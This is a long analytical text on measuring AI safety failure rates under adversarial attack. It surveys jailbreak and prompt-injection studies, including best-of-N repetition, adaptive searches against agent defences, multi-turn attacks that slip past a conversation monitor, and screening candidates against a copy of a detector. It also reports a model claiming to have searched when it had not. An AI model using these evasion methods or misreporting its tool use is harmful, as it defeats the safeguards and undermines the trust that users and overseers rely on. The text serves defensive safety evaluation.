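A measured failure rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which a system fails, and an attacker does not choose prompts at random from ordinary traffic. Imagine two assistants that each fail on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts. One fails on every prompt in a rare dialect and on nothing else, while the other's failures have no pattern that anyone can find. A random sample of traffic would show about the same failure rate for both, but an attacker who notices the dialect can make the first assistant fail every time by writing in it.

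An attacker with a worthwhile target and unlimited tries can succeed by repetition alone. Feedback and reuse make the attack easy. Each premise faces a serious objection, and some of these objections succeed for some systems.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The crudest attacker ignores the replies and draws prompts from ordinary traffic. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

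1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1 in 10,000, the chance that N = 10,000 independent tries all fail is 0.9999^10,000, or about 0.37, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With 30,000 tries, the chance is 95%. By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 30,000 test prompts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. If the model's failure rate equals that bound, an attacker who sends as many prompts as the developer did has a 95% chance of breaking it.

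The clean test does limit a blind attacker who has few tries, because the chance of success in N tries at failure rate p is at most N × p. A hundred blind tries at 1 in 10,000 give at most a 1% chance. But if hints from the replies raise the chance per try to 1%, 300 tries give a 95% chance of success. Copies of a prompt that has worked succeed less often in measurements than the near-100% rate one would expect. The last column below uses a repeat rate of 30%, from an experiment on text prompts.

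| Tries | 1 in 10,000 per try | 1% per try | 30% per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 97% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The developer's test supports only the first of these columns. Nothing in it shows how quickly an attacker can move to the others.

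### Failures worth finding

The clean test counted every forbidden answer, including many that would be useless to an attacker. A rude reply or a garbled recipe may break the developer's rules without helping anyone do harm. If F contained only failures like these, no amount of searching would make the world worse off.

Published attack success rates are often too high. Soosahabi and Namsani (2026), in *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems*, ran an automated attack program called GPTFuzz against two models behind a content filter. The program counted 45 successes in 100 runs. The researchers then had two other models check the answers, settled disagreements by hand, and found that only 20 contained harmful content that somebody could act on.

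Twenty is still well above zero, and the argument needs only some harmful failures, so anyone raising this objection has to show that F contains none. Showing this is hardest for agents, systems that use a language model to act, for example by sending emails or making payments. When an agent sends a patient's records to a stranger, the forbidden act is itself the harm, so nobody needs to judge whether the text was useful.

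The objection holds when the system's design makes the harm impossible. A ticket assistant with no connection to the payment system can't leak card numbers, whatever anyone types. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke most of the published defences they tested, but they did not test designs that fix the system's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a design was guaranteed to fail. They add that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks and make the system noticeably less useful.

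### How success grows with the number of tries

An attacker who wants one particular answer will keep asking for it, so his requests aren't a sample of ordinary traffic. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, December 2024) automates this with a program that sends randomly altered versions of a single request until a grader reports a forbidden answer or the budget of N versions runs out. No version depends on the replies to earlier ones, which only determine when the program stops.

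"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" tested altered versions of 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Every answer that the grader flagged was reviewed by hand and counted as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of the 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain form, with 41% when given 100 altered versions of each request, and with 78% when given 10,000. GPT-4o complied with 50% at 100 versions, which cost $9, and with 89% at 10,000.

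Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date. The way they grow with N is still informative, because it doesn't match the table above. If all requests were equally hard to break, 41% after 100 tries would mean a chance of about 0.5% per try, and 1,000 tries would break more than 99% of the requests. Even 10,000 tries broke only 78%, because some requests break early and the rest take far longer.

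When an attacker keeps retrying one request, the average success rate after N tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N over the requests, where p_i is the chance of success per try for request i. Suppose half the requests have a chance of 2 in 10,000 and the other half have none. The average chance is 1 in 10,000, but after 10,000 tries on each request the attacker has broken 43% of them, compared with 63% if every request had the average chance. He can never break more than 50%. For a given average chance per try, differences between requests always lower the average success rate after repeated tries, but they don't make the easiest requests any harder to break.

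Hughes and colleagues summarised their curves with a power law. If S is the share of requests broken after N tries,

−ln S = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted for each model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −ln S is 0.89 at 100 tries and 0.25 at 10,000, which makes b about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in tries then nearly halves −ln S, and 100,000 tries should break about 88% of the requests. Fitted to the first 1,000 tries only, such laws predicted the final success rates with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. A developer can therefore estimate what a richer attacker would achieve from a fairly cheap test, at least for this one method.

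*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the law but keeps its practical use. In the paper's model, each request has its own level of resistance, and these levels follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The fit for one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, implies that an attack succeeds on about 1.2% of tries for the median request, 0.2% for a request one standard deviation harder, and 7% for one a standard deviation easier. After 100 tries, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 71% for the median request, 19% for the harder one, and more than 99% for the easier one. Parameters fitted to runs of up to 100 altered versions of a request predicted the results at 10,000.

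On this account, the exponent b isn't constant. Very hard requests are rarer than a power law allows, so extrapolating from small N underestimates a persistent attacker's success rate. The forecasts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* were too low for the models with the highest final success rates. Biroli tested only small open models, mostly by adding random noise inside the model, a method that requires a copy of the model's files. A check with altered text gave the same structure.

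Both calculations assume that the tries differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a best-of-N figure is meaningful only if they do, and that the difference has to come from randomness in the prompt or the target. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail today and succeed tomorrow. If a developer removes that randomness, sending one prompt 10,000 times amounts to a single try. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct replies by N. In its main experiments, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

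For a system behind a filter, Soosahabi and Namsani show when success becomes certain in the long run. Let m be the share of harmful answers that the filter misses, and j the share of real successes that the attacker's own automatic judge overlooks. In the worst case for the defender, every prompt would get a harmful answer if the filter did not step in. The chance per try is then m(1 − j), and the chance of success within N tries is

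1 − (1 − m(1 − j))^N.

If a filter misses 1% of attempts and a judge overlooks 20% of those misses, each try has a 0.8% chance of a detected success, and 300 tries have a 91% chance of producing at least one. As the number of tries N grows, this probability tends to 1 for any nonzero miss rate m. This limit doesn't require the tries to be independent or equally likely to succeed, but the chance of a hit must not fall toward zero as the search continues.

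Rate limits and bans are the obvious way to reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a provider closes an account after five refused prompts. An attacker with a 1% chance per try then has about a 5% chance per account and needs 60 accounts for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A blind attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try needs 6,000 accounts, which is enough to discourage most people. A provider would do better still if it could also make each new try half as likely to succeed as the last. An attacker who starts with a 1% chance would then have at most a 2% chance in total, however many tries they made.

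Bans work well against blind repetition but less well against informed attackers. They also count attempts separately for each account, although many people may be attacking at once. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition to make AI agents break their own rules, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, an average of some 900 each, on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29, and every model broke every tested rule at least once. The organisers invited the attempts and paid for results, so the competition doesn't show what the same people would have achieved if a provider had been closing their accounts.

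An attacker can also avoid bans by searching for failures on a different model. He can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters, and run it on a private computer, where no provider counts his attempts. He can then try whatever works on his target model, where he may need only a few attempts.

### Feedback, and fixed against adaptive attacks

Most published tests of defences use fixed attacks, which are lists of prompts written before the defence existed. An adaptive attack changes its prompts in response to the defence. The difference between their success rates is a fair measure of how much feedback and knowledge of the defence help an attacker.

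Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences using standard optimisation methods and a human contest with more than 500 participants. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Each attack method repeatedly proposes prompts, scores the results, keeps the promising prompts and revises them. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

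Some of the clearest comparisons come from AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent reads emails and files that may contain hidden instructions. A second language model proposed prompts and revised them based on the agent's reactions, with a limit of 800 queries per task. The table shows some of the results. Spotlighting marks which text the agent should trust, PIGuard is a filter, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions.

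| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack failed on all 80 tasks against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence. A tester who treated the tasks as a random sample would conclude by the rule of three that this kind of attack succeeds less than about 4% of the time. The search succeeded on three tasks in four, and where it succeeded it typically needed about 60 informed queries. The median query counts leave out the tasks that the search never broke, so they somewhat understate how many queries an attacker needs.

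Some defences did reduce the search's success. Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47% on GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard held it to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the agent's success at its ordinary work fell from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken with plenty of computing power and an attack chosen to suit it. They did not try to measure how much effort a break takes, and a defence that fails their test may still take an expert many hours to break. The models date from 2025, and the rates should not be carried over to later ones.

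In the human contest too, the success rate per submission made the defences look strong, although somebody got through each of them. Contestants could watch the agent's actions but did not know which defences might be in place. Their success rate per submission was often below 5%. With MELON in front of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort it was 1.1%, close to the 1% column in the first table, where 300 tries give a 95% chance of at least one success. A few published rates are 0.0%, but these are presumably rounded, because the paper states that competitors beat every challenge.

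One of the automated attacks shows how feedback helps an attacker. The attacking model first tried simple prompts against a defence called Data Sentinel, and all of them failed with similarly poor scores. Midway through, a few prompts got partly past the defence, and the model quickly refined those into one that worked.

A defender might therefore try to withhold any feedback the attacker could learn from. Nasr and colleagues concede that with only a yes or no after each try, their method would become essentially a random search. That would move the attacker back towards the first column of the arithmetic. Soosahabi and Namsani go further and propose false feedback. Their system answers a suspicious prompt with harmless text that looks cooperative, so that the attacker's automatic judge wrongly reports a success. The attacker then has to check the reported successes by hand, and can make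 only K checks.

If g is the share of these decoys that fool the judge, success in the worst case no longer tends to 1. However many tries the attacker makes, it stays at or below

1 − (1 + m(1 − j) / (g(1 − m)))^(−K).

If decoys fool the earlier judge half the time, with m = 1% and j = 20%, an attacker who checks one candidate succeeds at most 1.6% of the time. In the paper's experiments, which used 50 harmful goals and two models, GPTFuzz had 10 genuine successes on each model against ordinary blocking. Against decoys, it had none on one model and one on the other. Another attack, PAIR, fell from five successes on each model to none.

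This is the best available objection to the feedback premise, and it works against fully automatic attacks. It weakens as the attacker checks more answers. In the example above, ten checks raise the ceiling to 15% and a hundred raise it to 80%. It also doesn't apply when the attacker can easily see the outcome directly, as he can when he has told an agent to email him a file. Decoys also harm honest users whom the filter wrongly suspects. The nurse who asks about a lethal dose would get confident text designed to be useless instead of a refusal, which she could recognise and work around. The authors work for Keysight, a maker of test equipment, and the result needs confirmation by people with no stake in the method.

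Feedback helps even users who don't invent new jailbreaks. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested programs that choose from existing jailbreaks based on what has worked so far. With the 60 best jailbreaks removed and only the 10 worst left, the programs succeeded about half the time, averaged over 15 models. Choosing at random from the same 10 succeeded about 20% of the time.

### Reuse, sharing and patches

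A prompt that worked once doesn't always work again. When Hughes and colleagues sent each of their successful text prompts another 100 times, the prompts produced a harmful answer about 30% of the time. The rate was 46% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their search had often found prompts that worked by chance rather than reliably.

This is a small inconvenience for the attacker, since nine tries at 30% each have a 96% chance of at least one success. Sharing the prompt makes a much larger difference. If somebody posts it on a forum and 1,000 people send it once each, about 300 of them get the forbidden answer. If each person had instead sent one prompt drawn from ordinary traffic, where 1 in 10,000 prompts gets such an answer, the expected number of successes would be 0.1.

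A developer could make the model deterministic, so that it gives the same answer to the same prompt every time. Users could then no longer make a failed prompt work by resending it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that this nevertheless makes matters worse, because an exploit becomes reliably repeatable once someone has found it. The paper is a polemic in favour of randomness, but this point is consistent with the resending experiment. With the randomness turned down as far as the interface allowed, each successful prompt tended either to work nearly always or to stop working.

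Shared prompts can also work on models and tasks other than the ones they were written for. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 attacks from the successful entries in their competition and replayed them on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. A single query made models break between 20% and 60% of the rules, depending on the model, and ten queries brought most models close to 100%. One prompt template, with only the harmful task changed, worked for 58% of the rules on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models also tended to work on the weaker ones. The researchers already knew these prompts were effective, so the figures measure how useful the results of a search are to the next user, not how hard the search was.

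Developers naturally respond to reused jailbreaks by patching. A developer who sees a jailbreak on a forum can block it within days, and widely known prompts are the easiest to block. Patching limits how long each copied prompt is useful but does little about the next one. The programs in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* kept working without the 60 best prompts. The developer also has to block a family of prompts rather than a single string, without refusing honest requests that resemble them.

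Patches reach only the systems that somebody maintains. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested six open-weight models on a local computer, where no provider watches for abuse. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and added six published defences that inspect or alter the input, five for single prompts and one that monitors whole conversations. The prompts were fluent, ordinary-looking text, and nobody adapted them to the defences.

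Without any defence, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With the five single-prompt defences, the averages ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%, so some defences slightly raised the success rate. Attackers did better than they had with no defence in 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence. One defence changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. It raised the success rate on the model Phi-4 from 24% to 38%.

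The averages don't show how much the models differed. Without defenses, four of the six refused all 100 prompts, and every successful attack was against Phi-4 or Granite 4.1. A buyer who saw only those results would reasonably choose one of the four. The researchers then spread the harmful requests over four turns of conversation, with each message harmless in itself, and kept the conversation monitor running. These attacks succeeded in 75.7% of conversations with DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all 100 of the original prompts, and in an average of 42.1% across all six models. The researchers didn't run the same conversations without the monitor, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it helped.

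The monitor raised no alarm in 88% of the conversations in which the attack succeeded, and it flagged 15% of those in which the attack failed. An operator who relied on its alarms to decide what to patch would have missed most of the prompts that worked.

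## What a distribution-based definition can still support

Most people who use a chat assistant aren't trying to make it fail. A passenger who asks a railway company's assistant about refunds may get a forbidden answer, but he didn't choose his question to produce one. For users like him, the sampling assumption is roughly as reasonable as it is for weather, and the 3/n bound still applies. A distribution-based definition can therefore support claims about accidental failures, which people meet by chance, but not the same claims about sought failures, which somebody finds by search.

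Both kinds of failure occur in the same traffic. Let s be the share of prompts that come from attackers, p the failure rate on everybody else's prompts, and q the failure rate on the attackers' prompts. The overall failure rate is

(1 − s) × p + s × q.

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of ordinary prompts and a fraction q of jailbreak attempts, and jailbreak attempts make up a share s of all prompts. The overall failure rate is at most p + s, because q can't exceed 1. If p is 1 in 10,000 and s is 1 in 2,000, at most 6 prompts in 10,000 fail, even if every jailbreak attempt succeeds. A provider could use that figure to decide how many moderators to hire, as long as it keeps measuring s. The figure doesn't help a provider worried about one person getting one dangerous answer, because s × q can be tiny even when q is close to 1.

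### Accidental failures in ordinary traffic

There is good evidence that sampling works for accidental failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could predict a new model's misbehaviour before release. They took real conversations with the model's predecessor, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and an automatic grader checked it for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies was the forecast.

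One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast rates in 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tools, and froze the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time in the categories where a comparison was possible, compared with 54% for a test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Such prompts are useful for finding failures, but they were a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet them.

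Overall, the forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, because many rates barely changed. The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software, such as the tools available. Changes in users' conversations would have put the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most, so ordinary traffic was fairly stable over these few months.

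The recorded traffic also includes attackers' messages, but the attackers wrote them for the old model. If someone reworded a request in response to a refusal, the simulation sends the same words to the new model. It can't include what that person would have tried after seeing the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues present their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic and warn that a large change in a model's abilities could make the forecasts unreliable. They also point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in a simulation of 1 million.

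### Forecasting rare failures at scale

Halving the 3/n bound requires doubling the sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to improve on this by getting more information from each test query. A query that usually gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. The paper calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it by sampling many replies to the same query or, for one particular harmful sentence, calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's words.

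Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few highest. Let T(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers assume that for large n

−ln T(n) = A × n^(−c),

where A and c are positive constants. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a form called the Gumbel distribution. If the scores −ln(−ln p) have such a tail, where p is now a query's elicitation probability, then the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

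Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. Let T be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln T falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds. At 10,000 queries it is 6.1, or a probability of about 1 in 460, and at 100,000 it is 4.1, or about 1 in 60. The developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to elicit the failure about once in every 60 attempts, although no query in the test came close to that rate.

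Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which is easier to compute than the probability of useful instructions. The tested models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations.

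The forecast depends on test queries and later queries coming from the same distribution. In this experiment, a program simulates "non-adaptive adversaries" who ask for chemical weapons, writing each query independently and without seeing any replies. The method can therefore predict what happens when 100 times as many such queries arrive. An attacker who improves his queries after each refusal soon stops drawing from the sampled distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt and leave the effect to later research. They also suggest using the method on live traffic, where a rising maximum would warn the developer before a failure occurs. This would detect some adaptation, but not a search run on a private copy of another model.

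Measuring the elicitation probabilities now takes fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution in which the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. The method alters the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, samples its answers, and weights each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need 30,000 answers without a failure just to establish an upper bound at that level.

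Each such estimate applies to one query, so someone still has to choose which queries to examine. That choice matters even when nobody is attacking the system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates vary substantially with the distribution of prompts.

### Allowing for a bounded shift

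A developer might concede that attackers draw from a different distribution and try to limit how different it is. Let P be the ordinary distribution of prompts and Q the attacker's, and suppose that Q gives no prompt more than K times its ordinary weight:

Q(x) ≤ K × P(x) for every prompt x.

Adding up both sides over all the prompts in the failure set F gives

Q(F) ≤ K × P(F).

P(F) is the ordinary failure rate p, so the attacker's failure rate is at most K × p. A developer can apply this bound without knowing which prompts are in F, but must test K times as many ordinary prompts to get the same guarantee for Q as for P.

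| K | Bound on Q(F) if p is 1 in 10,000 | Clean prompts needed for a 1 in 10,000 bound on Q(F) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 |
| 3 | 0.03% | 90,000 |
| 100 | 1% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 100% | 300 million |

With K = 10,000, the ordinary failure rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves the attacker's rate anywhere between 0 and 100%.

The inequality works well for ordinary drift. In the bank example, the share of disputed payments tripled. If the disputes stayed the same kind of request, no request became more than three times as common, so K is 3. The bound is 3.3 in 10,000, close to the actual new rate of about 3.1. The bank could justify a K of 3 or 5 from its own records of how much the mix of requests has varied. Williams and colleagues measured a factor of 2.5 for a chat assistant, which is similar evidence, though it describes the effect on failure rates and not the largest change in any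 prompt's frequency.

K is usually enormous for an attacker. If the attacker keeps sending a single prompt x, then Q(x) = 1 and K must be at least 1/P(x). An ordinary 100-token prompt in which each token had a 1 in 10 chance of following the ones before it has probability 10^(−100) under P, so K is at least 10^100. A jailbreak that nobody has thought of yet has an even smaller probability under P.

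Data from past attacks can show that a proposed K is too small, because the inequality also gives K ≥ Q(F)/P(F). If an assistant fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts but answers a copied jailbreak 30% of the time, the repeat rate in the Best-of-N experiment, K must be at least 3,000. Past attacks can't show that K is large enough, because the next attacker may concentrate on something the last one missed.

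Rate limits and bans don't supply a value of K either, because they restrict how many prompts a person can send, while K concerns which prompts they choose. Restricting the possible inputs would limit K. If a ticket machine has 50 buttons and customers press the least popular one in 1 press out of 5,000, then K can't exceed 5,000. But an engineer could press all 50 buttons, and would learn more from that than from sampling customers' presses.

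### Treating attacks as one more distribution

Another response is to collect attacks, treat them as a distribution, and measure the failure rate on a sample of them. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. They sent 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, to eight open-weight systems. Each system received every request in plain form and again after it was transformed by one of several known jailbreak techniques. The published figures cover 11 techniques. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% on transformed ones, and MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap.

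The researchers screened the requests partly by how systems responded to them, so even the 11% is not a rate in ordinary traffic. Their results still allow comparisons between systems. The three systems with 31 billion parameters or fewer had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues consider robustness as one explanation, but they also consider others. A system might misunderstand the transformed request, or it might refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. If it refuses based on appearance, an attack that looks different might still work.

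An average over attacks also understates how often someone who can choose among them will succeed. Suppose that one of the 11 techniques always works on some system and the other ten never do. The average success rate is 9%, but someone who tries all 11 will succeed every time. MLCommons keeps its exact prompts secret, partly to stop developers from tuning their models to them. This helps keep the test independent of the model, but attackers can use prompts that aren't on the list. The benchmark leaves out attacks spread over several turns of conversation, attacks on agents with tools, and any technique its makers would have had to invent. In the experiment described earlier, four-turn conversations often broke a model that had refused all 100 single-message prompts.

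*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a much more exact measurement, though again over a distribution that the researchers chose. Their program calculates bounds on the probability that a model's answer to one prompt is acceptable under a fixed rule. It begins with an empty answer and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished answer, recording the probability of every possible next token. It applies the rule to each completed answer. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 30% and the unacceptable ones 25%, the true probability of an acceptable answer lies between 30% and 75%. The researchers call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 90%, so this prompt would already qualify.

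They then extended the method from single prompts to a distribution. They paired ordinary requests with adversarial system prompts (instructions placed ahead of the user's text) from a bank of jailbreak personas, and drew 300 pairs at random for each of three tasks. One task tested whether models would reveal email addresses from the leaked Enron archive. On that task, at least 42% of the pairs in the distribution were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence. On a test of insecure code, the corresponding lower limit was at least 27% for every model.

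These are lower limits on risk, and they remain useful when an attacker searches. Someone who picks randomly from the same pairs will find a risky one at least 42% of the time, and someone who picks carefully should do better. An upper limit would not hold against an attacker who searches, because it would cover only random picks. A certificate over a distribution of attacks can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. The BEAVER results apply to answers of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and the method needs the model's own token probabilities, which most commercial services don't reveal.

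*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the share of attacks that a guardrail misses. The guardrail is a language model that follows written instructions to decide whether to block each input. The researchers search for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a chosen level, such as 10%. The guarantee holds with 90% confidence, provided that the attacks used for certification and those met later are independent draws from the same distribution. In the prompt-injection tests, every certified set of instructions stayed below its limit on fresh data.

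Jawad and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate and that it does not cover adaptive adversaries. A certified miss rate of 10% would allow about a 95% chance of at least one success in 29 independent tries. In tests with up to 100 variants of each attack, however, one strict version's miss rate stayed at or below 7%, while two sets of instructions optimised without a safety limit reached 80%. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of search, but the researchers treat it as a diagnostic outside the guarantee, and the strict version also blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the main test.

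Their second method shows how search weakens a statistical guarantee. It rewrites its instructions in response to earlier certification results, so it could end up fitted to the particular examples in the certification set. To prevent this, the researchers release only limited information about those examples after each attempt and stop when a fixed budget runs out. They can do this because they control the search, but no such budget limits an attacker looking for inputs that the finished guardrail misses.

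### Do attack prompts have to look unusual?

The bounded-shift argument would become useful again if attackers had to leave the region of ordinary prompts, because a filter could then stop them at the region's edge. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim about jailbreaks, saying they must "deviate from the statistical regularities" of natural language. Its detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and needs no examples of attacks. T3 uses three models that convert text into lists of numbers, with texts of similar meaning close together, and treats a new prompt as suspicious if it lies far from the safe ones.

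T3 does well when harmful text differs plainly from the safe examples. With its threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, it flagged 2% of safe prompts on one collection of offensive messages. It did much worse on benchmarks of harmful requests, where the better of its two versions flagged about 16% of safe prompts on AdvBench, 45% on JailbreakBench, 59% on HarmBench and 81% on XSTest. A version of the Llama Guard classifier flagged only 36% on HarmBench.

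Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on HILL, an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's questions. T3 caught 95% of these with 4.4% false alarms, so it can detect at least one attack designed to look innocent. But HILL was designed to get past a model's refusals, not to evade T3. In the main benchmarks, the safe prompts came from general collections of instructions, so a detector could often tell them from the harmful ones by subject alone. A harder test would compare disguised questions about poisonous gases with genuine ones from chemistry students.

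Other evidence shows that wording does not always reveal an attacker. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that models that resist strange optimised strings may still answer a harmful request in the past tense or in another language. Translation alone might not get past T3, whose accuracy varied little across 14 languages. But past-tense questions are ordinary English, and historians ask them all the time.

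Hu and colleagues also searched directly among natural-sounding prompts, to produce training data for a defence. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, so it can write a question to fit a given answer. For each of 100 harmful answers, they generated 1,000 candidate prompts, tried them on the target model, and kept the 16 that worked best. Prompts made by this kind of model transferred to other models much more often than optimised strings or randomly altered text. They did not test the prompts against T3, so its success rate on them is unknown.

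An attacker could add T3 to the same search. The safe examples T3 learned from and the three models that represent the text are public, so he could build a close copy and discard every candidate it flags. If the filter catches 95% of his candidates, he needs to start with 20 times as many, and he can do all the discarding on his own computer. This adds work but does not limit K. The filter measures whether a prompt lies in a region where safe prompts are common, and the attacker can still choose the prompts within that region that fail.

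Some harmful requests may be unusual in subject even when their wording is ordinary. A filter can use this, but honest people ask about the same subjects. Ganguly and colleagues tried to separate preferred from rejected answers in a collection where both contained profanity and often differed by only a word or two, and no method did significantly better than chance. They conclude that typicality works when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions, and they recommend passing borderline cases to a system that can reason about intent. That system still could not tell from the prompt alone whether the nurse or the poisoner had written it.

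## Worst-case definitions that cover every possible input

A worst-case definition makes no attempt to tell the nurse from the poisoner. The developer picks a set X of inputs and a small number e, and claims that

Pr[the system's output for x is forbidden] ≤ e, for every x in X.

The probability comes only from the system's own randomness. The claim doesn't depend on a distribution over inputs, so nobody has to estimate who will use the system, what they want or how often they will ask. An attacker who makes N tries has at most an N × e chance of succeeding at least once, even if he studies every reply before choosing his next input. If e is one in a billion, a million tries give him at most a 0.1% chance. The matching limit for a measured failure rate p, N × p, applies only to an attacker who draws prompts at random from ordinary traffic.

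To support a claim that no input in a set X produces a forbidden output, a developer needs a precise definition of X, a test that decides whether an output is forbidden, and either a check of every input in X or a proof that covers them all.

Checking every input works when X is small. Suppose a railway company replaces its chat assistant with a form that offers 200 departure stations, 200 destinations, 365 dates and four types of ticket. The form allows 58.4 million combinations, and testing them all at 100 a second takes about a week. If the system always gives the same answer to the same combination, even a hostile customer can't get an answer the company hasn't checked.

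Testing every possible input is infeasible when a system accepts free text. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10^29 of the roughly 10^470 prompts that are 100 tokens long. In a conversation, the input is the whole transcript so far, and if a transcript can run to 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^470,000 possible inputs.

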